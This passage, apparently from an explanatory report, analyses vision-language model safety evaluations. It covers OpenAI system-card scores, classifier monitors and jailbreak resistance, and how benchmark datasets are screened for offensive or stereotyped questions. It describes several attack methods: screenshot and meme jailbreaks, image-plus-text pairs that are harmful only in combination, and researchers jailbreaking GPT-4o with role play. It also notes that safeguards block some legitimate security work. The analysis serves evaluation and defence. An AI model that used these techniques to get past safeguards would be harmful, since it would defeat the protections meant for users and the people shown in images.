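| August | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | 1.8% / 1.4% | 9.4% / 5.0% | 6.6% / 7.7% | 8.6% / 1.4% |
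| August | GPT-5.6 Luna (August version) | 3.5% / 1.6% | 7.5% / 7.0% | 6.8% / 9.1% | 2.6% / 0.6% |

The unsafe share is lower with images in 17 of the 20 pairs, but this doesn't show that pictures make these models safer. OpenAI picked the text prompts for their difficulty and doesn't describe choosing the image prompts that way, so the image test may be easier. Measuring what a picture adds requires paired prompts, like those Ford and colleagues used on commercial models.

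Comparisons between models on the same test are more useful. In OpenAI's August self-harm tests, the original GPT-5.5 Instant gave unsafe answers to 13.2% of prompts with images, about eight times the rate of the reasoning model GPT-5.5. The gap was much smaller on text prompts, at 15.6% for Instant and 8.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran the tests at the lowest reasoning settings available in its products, so the models did little or no thinking before they answered.

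Reasoning may therefore help more when the model has to connect a picture with a question. Hu and colleagues' finding that an instruction to consider safety greatly improved LLaVA's answers would fit this. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's June update cut GPT-5.5 Instant's rate on images to 6.2%. The models also differ in their training, and the other three topics show smaller gaps.

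Small tests can miss real changes. In August, 5.0% of Sol's responses to extremist images were unsafe, compared with 1.8% for the model it replaced. OpenAI describes the two as on par because the difference wasn't statistically significant. That gap would be significant with about 250 prompts per model, assuming separate samples and an ordinary test at the 5% level. The extremism set is probably smaller, so it could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

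A model's scores can also change from one system card to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of the text prompts about violent crime. In the July card, the figure for the same model is 6.0%. OpenAI explains that it retests the latest version of each older model and that its tests vary somewhat from run to run. In the April card, GPT-5.5 also failed 13.2% of the text prompts about hate. OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The model was being marked down for acceptable answers, as in the prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed.

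OpenAI used to run image tests on illegal acts and attack planning. It removed them in April, saying that its general tests of forbidden content already measure those harms, and the two GPT-5.6 cards don't include them. The cards therefore give no separate image results for the requests that most resemble deliberate misuse, such as asking for help with a poisoning.

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally did better than Sol on image tests, apart from a decline on hate that wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI found Astra as good as Sol or better on text and other safety tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra, so these results will soon be out of date.

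### How a model's score relates to a product's safety

All the 2026 scores in the table are for models without the filters used in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes several layers of protection for GPT-5.6. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests. On Sol and Terra, the middle model of the family, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Another system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output. A third looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, which addresses Glukhov and colleagues' point that a user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

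A classifier that reads a model's internal activity may be able to detect a request hidden in a photo. A text filter never receives such a request, but the model has to process it to act on it. Whether the classifier recognises it as reliably as a typed request would depend on its training examples.

Single-prompt tests can't measure the effect of account controls. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as high risk, so the same question may get an answer on one account and a refusal on another. OpenAI also lists offline detection, which looks for abuse after it happens.

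OpenAI estimates that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of that activity is legitimate security work. OpenAI accepts that the safeguards get in the way of harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Published gains in resisting jailbreaks also need careful interpretation. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while Sol refused only 59%. Astra's card includes a fixed set of jailbreaks in cybersecurity and other areas, written to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to do badly on it. Some of Astra's lead on that set therefore comes from the choice of prompts. To check that Astra hadn't just memorised its training examples, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that wasn't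 used in the training.

The July card's best evidence about ordinary use is a forecast. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the final answer in each, and labelled the new answers automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would break its harassment policy. In the deliberately difficult text test for hate, which now includes harassment, 1.8% of Sol's answers were unsafe, or 1,800 in 100,000. That is roughly 200 times the forecast rate, which shows how much a failure rate depends on what people ask.

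OpenAI checked the method by forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour from its own conversations. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, with larger errors for rare kinds of content. The forecasts are accurate enough to reveal a large change in ordinary use.

The forecast is less informative about misuse. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and people planning something harmful may be less likely to agree to that. Sol also rewrote only the last answer in each conversation, so users could not adapt to its refusals. Most importantly for vision-language models, OpenAI left out every conversation that included images or other media.

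Developers also choose what to include in their cards. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the July card, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's cards contain a lot that OpenAI's leave out. When a figure is missing, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer didn't run the test or ran it and kept the result private.

### Misuse that becomes public

In late 2025 and early 2026, users obtained sexualised images from Grok, xAI's chatbot, by typing short instructions. Misusing a deployed system can therefore take very little skill with words. The case doesn't show how often vision-language models give harmful answers, because those models answer in text and the output here was an image.

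In a screenshot jailbreak, the picture only carries words that the user could have typed. But when someone uploads a photo of a real person and asks for a sexualised version, the photo makes the result harmful to that person, because a written description would produce a picture of somebody else. The instruction may also look harmless by itself, since a clothing shop might legitimately ask for the same change of outfit on a photo of a model. A filter therefore has to check the photo and the words together.

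Developers can test such a system with its filters on. OpenAI tested the complete system for its ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. It counted the cases in which the system made a safe image separately from those in which it blocked an unsafe one. These results are closer to what a user would experience than a score for the model alone. OpenAI cautions that the prompts were unusually difficult, so the results don't show how often forbidden images appear in normal use.

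Public cases can't supply that rate either, because they are only the part of misuse that somebody noticed and chose to report:

published cases = cases of misuse × share detected × share of those published

Published cases can misrepresent how common each kind of misuse is, because some kinds are easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model through text and another 1,000 through pictures. If the developer detects 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, and publishes one detected case in ten, readers will learn of 20 text cases and five picture cases. Misuse through text will look four times as common, although the two were equally common. Such a gap in detection is plausible because developers can't search for jailbreaks in images with the simple text-matching methods they use on typed prompts, as OpenAI noted in 2023. Misuse involving pictures can also be overrepresented,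 because a sexualised picture posted online is visible to victims, journalists and regulators, while harmful advice in a private chat may be seen only by the person who asked for it.

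## Checking benchmark questions for malicious or offensive content

Researchers train and test vision-language models on far more questions than they can read, and some of those questions may be offensive. Prasad and colleagues' method also uses a model to rewrite each question, which could add an insult or a malicious suggestion that wasn't there before. They read 250 of the rewritten questions and found no malicious or offensive intent. The strength of this evidence depends on where the questions came from and how rare offensive ones are.

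### Where the questions came from

The questions in VQAv2 come from a dataset of about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *VQA*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, wrote three questions for each image. According to *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016), the researchers tried asking for questions that would be difficult for a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot". They chose the robot because it led to more varied and difficult questions.

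In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) turned this dataset into VQAv2 to fix a different problem. Models could answer many questions in the first dataset without using the image. For example, "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a". For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more workers then answered the question about the new image. VQAv2 has about 1.1 million question-image pairs.

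Goyal and colleagues describe no check for offensive questions. If the first dataset contained one and a worker found a suitable second image, the question appears twice in the new dataset. Their procedure kept out some misleading pairs, because anything a question assumed had to be true of the new image. For example, a worker couldn't pair "What is the woman doing?" with a picture that had no woman in it.

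A-OKVQA had stricter vetting. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) report in *A-OKVQA* that 437 workers wrote its questions about photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that VQAv2 also uses. Each question had to require looking at the image, call for common sense or specialised knowledge, take more thought than recognising an object, and differ from earlier questions. The researchers removed questions that an existing model answered correctly. Three other workers then judged each remaining question, and at least two had to agree that it met the criteria. These steps excluded 37,687 questions, about 60%, and left 24,903.

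Schwenk and colleagues don't list offensiveness among their criteria. A reviewer may have rejected an offensive question for a different reason, but people checking for one fault can easily miss another. *OK-VQA* (2019), the predecessor of A-OKVQA, also filtered its questions by hand to keep those that need outside knowledge. A later audit still found stereotyped examples in OK-VQA.

More recent vetting also focuses on whether questions and answers are correct. For *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), experts independently answered 900 of 30,000 questions, and their answers matched the dataset's 98.7% of the time. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reviews tools for finding invalid questions and questions that a model can answer without the picture.

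Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that offensive questions and images could remain in VQAv2 and A-OKVQA because the datasets are so large. Their ethics statement doesn't mention VizWiz, a third dataset they tested, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photos. According to *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), the dataset's creators restricted the task of answering these questions to workers comfortable with adult content, because photos from real users might include nudity.

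### How the rewriting works

RepARe, a method by Prasad and colleagues, adds details from the image to a vague question. For instance, it changed "Why would you use this bag?" to "Why would you use this suitcase packed on both sides?"

The method starts by extracting keywords from the question with ordinary software. The vision-language model then writes a caption of the image and a short line of reasoning about the question, to identify other objects that may matter. The model describes these objects. Without using the image, its language backbone then combines the details with the original question to write four new versions of it.

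A separate model discards any version that contradicts the original. The vision-language model answers each remaining question, including the original, and RepARe keeps the one with the highest

score = p(answer | image, question)

If the model gives its answer to the original question a probability of 0.41 and its answer to a rewritten question a probability of 0.78, RepARe keeps the rewritten question. It makes this choice without using the right answer. On models from 2023, this raised accuracy by up to 3.85 percentage points on VQAv2, 6.41 on A-OKVQA when the model had to write its own answer, and 7.94 on VizWiz.

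In one of their control experiments, they paraphrased the VQAv2 questions without adding information, then used the correct answers to pick the best version of each. This raised the accuracy of the model BLIP-2 from 62.58% to 70.99%. Part of that gain comes from having several tries at each question. The result still suggests that a user can change a model's answer by changing only the wording of a question, as the misuse argument assumes, although the experiment measured accuracy rather than harm.

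Neither of RepARe's two filters checks for offensive content. "What is the shabby-looking man doing?" doesn't contradict "What is the man doing?", so it could pass the first filter. The confidence score could even favour a stereotype. If a question asks what job a woman has, and one version adds that she is standing in a kitchen, the model may answer "cook" more confidently than it answers the original, even though nothing in the picture shows her job. Prasad and colleagues did not test for this.

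RepARe is also designed to preserve the user's meaning, so a malicious question should stay malicious. Prasad and colleagues treat this as a separate issue that affects all language models. Their manual check was only meant to test whether the rewriting itself produces offensive questions.

### What 250 clean questions show

If a share p of all the rewritten questions is offensive, a random sample of 250 contains none of them with probability

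(1 − p)^250

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1.19%. Statisticians call that value the 95% upper bound, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. A clean sample is therefore compatible with up to 1,190 offensive questions per 100,000. The table shows how likely a sample of 250 is to be clean at lower rates, and how many clean questions would be needed to rule out each rate with 95% confidence.

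| True rate | Offensive questions in 100,000 | Chance that 250 are all clean | Clean questions needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 98% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 78% | about 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 29% | about 600 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8% | about 300 |
| 1.19% | 1,190 | 5% | 250 |

The check is good evidence against a high rate of offensive questions. If RepARe had made 5% of its questions offensive, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been less than one in 300,000. But the check can't show that offensive questions are rare enough to ignore in a large dataset. VQAv2's validation set has 214,000 question-image pairs, so a rate of 1.19% would mean about 2,500 offensive rewritten questions.

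The calculation also assumes that the sample was random and that the readers noticed every offensive question. Prasad and colleagues don't explain in their statement how they chose the 250 or how many people read them. If readers notice only a share s of the offensive questions, the bound becomes

upper bound = 1.19% / s

With s at 70%, it rises to 1.7%. If all 250 questions came from one dataset, the bound applies only to that dataset.

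Sensitive subjects are also so rare that a small random sample will usually miss them. The word "race" or "ethnicity" appears in 799 of the 658,000 VQAv2 questions with published answers. A random sample of 250 would include none of these about 74% of the time. To find out how RepARe handles such questions, someone would have to select them deliberately and compare each one before and after rewriting.

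Reading the questions also doesn't show whether a model's answers will be offensive. A model can answer an innocent question like "What is she doing?" in a sexist way.

### Stereotypes in the datasets

In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) audited both the questions and the answers in VQAv2 and four other datasets, but not A-OKVQA. They used word lists to find questions about men, women and race, counted the answers, and read more than 300 samples from each dataset. They also read all the questions that mention race or ethnicity.

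They found about twice as many questions about men as about women. To see which answers go with which gender, they had to correct for that imbalance:

bias score = count for men / (count for men + r × count for women)

Here r is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women, which is 2.05 in VQAv2. A score of 0.5 means an answer is equally common for both. "Skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women, so its score is 835 / (835 + 123), or 0.87. This skew is not insulting, and it may partly reflect who skateboards, though Hirota and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true proportions. A model trained on such data may still learn to base its answers on a person's gender instead of the picture.

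The samples read by hand included clearer problems. One question asks what two women are talking about, which a photograph can't show, and the accepted answers include "men", "hair" and "shopping". Another asks what a woman standing at a mirror with a camera is doing, and one answer is "flirt". Somebody answered "White" to a question about race when the picture showed only a person's fingertips. Some questions were themselves offensive, including one with a sexual connotation about the woman in the picture.

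The table shows how each dataset was made and whether Hirota and colleagues found stereotyped samples in it. The shares in the fourth column are calculated from their counts. They examined about a fifth of the questions in GQA.

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Was there a check that the image gives the answer? | Questions that mention race or ethnicity | Stereotyped samples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
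| VQAv2 | Workers | No | 799 of 658,000 (0.12%) | Yes |
| OK-VQA | Workers | No | 30 of 14,000 (0.21%) | Yes |
| Visual Genome | Workers | Instructions to avoid speculation | 619 of 1.7 million (0.04%) | Yes |
| Visual7W | Workers | Instructions and a check by other workers | 74 of 327,000 (0.02%) | No |
| GQA | A program | Program used only objects listed for the image | 85 of 4.3 million (0.002%) | No |

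Hirota and colleagues conclude that stereotypes mostly enter through questions that the image can't answer, because workers rely on their own assumptions instead. In VQAv2 and OK-VQA, the people who answered the questions hadn't written them, so they often had to guess what the writer meant. Workers on both Visual Genome and Visual7W were told to avoid speculative questions. Those instructions alone were evidently not enough, because stereotypes appeared in Visual Genome but not in Visual7W, where other people also checked the results.

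Five datasets are too few to prove the explanation, and the clean results are less certain than they look. If the researchers had read 300 random questions from GQA and found none that were malicious or offensive, the 95% upper bound on the share of such questions would still be about 1%, or more than 200,000 of its 22.7 million questions. A better reason to trust GQA is that a program wrote both the questions and answers from templates and lists of visible objects, so people had little opportunity to introduce prejudice.

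Their percentages for race also exaggerate the difference between Visual Genome and Visual7W. They published 0.43% and 0.05%, but their own counts give roughly 0.04% and 0.02%. The check by other workers may therefore have removed fewer questions about race than the published figures imply.

A-OKVQA's questions could have the same weakness, because a separate group of workers supplied most of the answers. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) counts an A-OKVQA question as answerable if at least three of its ten answers are equivalent, and 86% of the questions pass. A search for stereotypes could sensibly start with the other 14%, but questions that pass may contain them too, since three workers can share the same prejudice.

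### Collecting harmful questions on purpose

Researchers who build safety tests have to do the opposite, keeping the harmful questions and removing the harmless ones. A harmless question left in by mistake makes a model look less safe than it is, as with the requests for dating tips that Chouldechova and colleagues found in an earlier evaluation.

Luo and colleagues assembled RedTeam-2K, the 2,000 requests on which they based their jailbreak prompts, from eight sources. Five are existing datasets. The other three are requests that GPT wrote, requests that GPT reworded, and requests that people wrote or revised. About 48.5% of the collection was new.

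Luo and colleagues went through three of the existing datasets and found some requests that people would consider safe and others whose meaning was unclear. They revised these by hand and added them to the handmade group. So even datasets built to be harmful needed screening. They also discarded GPT's requests that were too similar to ones already in the collection. Otherwise, a test might contain hundreds of versions of the same request and reveal little about other kinds.

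Models make this work faster, but their safety training interferes with it. For *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write harmful instructions to go with internet memes. It usually refused, so they in effect jailbroke it, using role play and strict output formats. Researchers who accept the refusals may end up with a test that has too few of the most serious requests.

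*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a way to find harmful questions for ordinary photographs. For each of the 122,218 photos in the training and validation parts of COCO, the model Qwen3-VL-32B judges whether a question could be harmful in combination with the photo and, if so, writes it. The question must then pass three checks. Each photo whose question passes is used for one request to refuse and one harmless request, which should discourage a model from learning to refuse whenever it sees a certain kind of picture.

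The pictures in VQAv2 and A-OKVQA also come from COCO. So a dataset can consist entirely of innocent photos and still contain harmful questions about them. The main weakness of this approach is that the same model writes and checks the questions. If it misinterprets a photo while writing a question, it may repeat the error while checking.

Human review can reject most of what a model produces. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, gave GPT-4o 2,000 pictures and asked for questions that looked safe but could lead to harm. They got only 1,019 questions, partly because the model refused many requests. A check of the text alone removed 55 that were openly unsafe. Human reviewers kept 102 of the remaining 964. They also rejected questions that were too easy or repeated what the picture showed, so the other 862 weren't necessarily harmless.

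### Why classifiers miss offensive questions

Nobody can read a million questions closely, so screening at that scale needs a classifier. Filters have theoretical limits, and practical difficulties also cause many errors.

A word that is an insult in one community may be a friendly greeting in another. A classifier trained on few examples of a dialect may label its everyday expressions as hostile, and may miss insults that only speakers of that dialect would recognise.

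A text-only classifier can't catch questions like those in MSTS, which are harmful only in combination with their images.

Wang and colleagues built their whole test from pairs like this, the opposite of pairs with visual leakage. In one example, the picture is a view from a rooftop and the text asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. Microsoft's safety filter for GPT-4V rated about 95% of the test's inputs safe, and Google's filter for Gemini about 96%.

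Wang and colleagues took these ratings as confirmation that the pictures and texts were harmless by themselves. The ratings also mean that either filter, if used to screen a dataset, would let nearly every pair through. The filters were designed to detect openly hateful, sexual or violent content and self-harm, so they weren't suited to screening such pairs. GPT-4V gave safe answers to only about 53% of the test's human-written questions, so a better classifier wasn't easy to find at that time.

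Memes can hide an insult in the same way. A photo of a pig is harmless, and so is the sentence "I saw your new profile picture", but together they insult somebody. Lee, Jang and colleagues warn that an innocent-looking meme can mislead moderation systems. In their tests, adding a meme also made models more likely to follow an openly harmful instruction. The share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 18.1% without the meme to 50.9% with it.

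People don't always agree on what is harmful either, which limits how well anybody can train or test a classifier. The researchers who labelled the 4,000 MSTS answers for Röttger and colleagues agreed on safety 97.4% of the time. The other 2.6% comes to 104 disagreements, which is a lot when only about 180 answers were unsafe. They disagreed on 803 answers when finer categories also counted, such as whether an answer refused or only described the picture.

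Researchers often correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If two people each marked a random 5% of the answers as unsafe, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. The observed agreement was 97.4%, so κ is (0.974 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.73, as Röttger and colleagues report. That is good but far from perfect agreement, even though the people marking the answers were AI safety researchers with guidelines to follow. Crowd workers judging whether a joke is offensive would probably agree less.

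### How well classifiers do

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether eight AI systems could reproduce the human labels. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that the system flagged.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 54% | 20% |
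| Llama 3.2 90B | 57% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 55% | 20% |
| LlavaGuard 34B | 7% | 5% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 2% | 10% |

Gemini had the best balance, but nearly half of the answers it flagged were safe, and it missed almost a third of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o missed few unsafe answers, but about four in five of those it flagged were safe. The last three systems are specialised safety classifiers, and none did better than the general models. About 4.5% of all the answers were unsafe, so flagging answers at random would have given a precision of about 4.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service did worse than that. It may have flagged answers for mentioning dangerous subjects, even when they warned against them.

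These systems date from 2024 and judged answers rather than questions, so their accuracy may be different when they screen questions. We can still use the results to estimate how a classifier with this level of accuracy would perform on a dataset where offensive questions are rare.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 questions, 500 (0.5%) of them offensive. A classifier with Gemini's recall of 68% catches 340 and misses 160. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,500 harmless questions, somewhat below the 2.9% implied by Gemini's results, it flags 1,990 harmless questions. Only 340 of the 2,330 flagged questions are offensive, a precision of about 15%.

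The precision is so much lower than Gemini's 53% mainly because offensive items are nine times rarer in this example. In general,

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of offensive items and f is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. When p is very small, even a low f produces more false alarms than correct ones.

Newer classifiers score better, but the same problem affects them. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) presents a classifier that reads a question together with a model's reasoning and answer. On a set of text-only items, it reached 88.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 88.1%, slightly below the 90.7% and 90.2% of a specialised text classifier. Training on pictures as well as text evidently did little harm to its performance on text.

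A classifier that caught 85% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless ones would get about the same scores on a test with equal numbers of each. In the dataset of 100,000 questions, it would catch 425 of the 500 offensive ones but also flag 7,960 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 5%. A classifier with a good F1 score on a balanced test can therefore still leave people with many harmless questions to read, and a developer needs to know f to predict how many.

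An average over many test sets can also hide poor results on the small ones. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a classifier for text, images, video and audio, and evaluates it on 24 sets of prompts and eight sets of responses. The sets range from about 100 items to 14,000, and the overall average gives each item equal weight, so the largest set counts about 140 times as much as the smallest. If the pairs that are harmful only in combination are in a small set, a classifier could miss most of them and still have a high average. Images may also remain somewhat harder to classify than text, since SafeAtlas-VL's largest filter scored slightly lower on them.

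To address the combination problem, *Omni-UBench* (2026) prompts classifiers to look for risks in each medium separately and for risks that arise when the media interact. Its training data for classifiers includes 200 harmful requests from RedTeam-2K, and its test uses other requests from the same collection. Because these requests are similar in style, a classifier trained on this data may score higher on that part of the test than it would on unfamiliar questions.

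The classifier in *OmniGuard* (2025) gives a label, a harm category and a written explanation. The explanation could help a human reviewer decide quickly whether a flag is a false alarm, as long as they don't accept a plausible explanation without reading the question.

Researchers also need to check that a classifier's definition of harm matches their own. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) tests nine kinds of content, including political sensitivity and copyright, and Omni-UBench has a category for unlicensed advice. A classifier with such categories might flag a question about an election poster or a painkiller. The flag could be correct under the classifier's definition but unhelpful to researchers who, like Prasad and colleagues, are looking for malicious or offensive intent.

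### Choosing what to read

The purpose of the screening determines which questions people should read. To estimate how common offensive questions are, they need a random sample, because they can't calculate an upper bound on the proportion without one. But reading at random is a slow way to find offensive questions. If 500 of a dataset's 100,000 questions are offensive, someone who reads 2,330 at random will find about 12 of them.

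Someone who reads the 2,330 questions the classifier flagged will find 340 malicious or offensive ones, assuming they recognise every one. At ten seconds a question, this takes about six and a half hours. Reading the 30,000 questions needed for a bound of one in 10,000 would take about 83 hours.

Reviewers can learn little about what the classifier missed from the questions it flagged. If it can't recognise insults in a particular dialect, those insults will all be among the questions that nobody reads. The classifier flags 2,330 questions and leaves 97,670, of which 160 are offensive. A random sample of 250 unflagged questions would contain no offensive ones about two times in three, so a quick check at the end could easily give false reassurance.

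A sensible compromise is to read everything the classifier flags and a larger random sample of the rest. If 1,000 unflagged questions are all clean, the upper bound on the share that is offensive is 0.3%, or about 290 of the remaining questions. *Multi-PA* (2024) reports a similar combination, used to find pictures that didn't match their question templates. An automatic filter removed about 22% of the images. People then checked about 1% of the rest and found that fewer than 5% of those items didn't match.

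Researchers can also focus on topics where they expect problems, as Hirota and colleagues did when they read every question that mentioned race or ethnicity. This finds problems that a random sample would miss, but only on topics the researchers thought to check.

Hirota and colleagues propose that people who use a dataset report problems on a shared platform, and that its developers review the reports regularly. Users come from more backgrounds than a small research team, so they may recognise insults that the team doesn't. But many people who run a benchmark look only at the score, not the questions. The number of reports also doesn't show what share of the questions are malicious or offensive, because nobody knows how many questions the users have read. And corrections come too late for models already trained on the old version.

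Preventing some of these problems takes less work than checking for them later. Hirota and colleagues note that dataset creators rarely give workers ethical instructions, and recommend adding them. They also suggest training a model to identify questions that can't be answered from the image. This would address the source of many stereotyped answers without anyone having to define offence, but it wouldn't catch a rude question about something plainly visible.

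### What to remove

Developers could avoid reading the flagged questions by deleting them all. In the example, this would remove 340 offensive questions and 1,990 harmless ones, only 2% of the harmless total. But almost all of the harmless questions removed may be about a few subjects. A random 100,000 questions from VQAv2 would include about 120 that mention race or ethnicity. A classifier that reacts to such mentions could flag all 120 and still have a false-alarm rate of 2%. Deleting them would leave the dataset with no questions on the subject, and its developers might not notice.

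Stricter control over the questions has a similar drawback. GQA and Visual7W had no stereotyped samples in the audit, but Hirota and colleagues note that the answers in these datasets are less varied. Removing every question that can't be answered from the image would also make a dataset less representative of real use. Blind people who photograph something can't see whether the picture shows what they are asking about, so a model that helps them must be trained to report when the picture doesn't show it.

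Hirota and colleagues discourage questions about race in visual question answering datasets, because people can rarely tell the answer from a picture. That seems right for a dataset meant to test whether a model can see. But a developer who wants to know whether a model guesses people's race has to ask such questions, so they still belong in a separate test for bias.

For many of the stereotyped samples, it is better to change the answer and keep the question. One of the workers asked what the two women were talking about answered "unknown". If the dataset accepted only that answer, a model would get credit for indicating that the picture doesn't show the topic, whereas now it can get credit for "shopping". Finding and relabelling these questions takes more work than deleting them. Relabelling also doesn't help when the question itself is insulting, as with the sexual remark about a woman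 in a photograph, so those questions have to be deleted.
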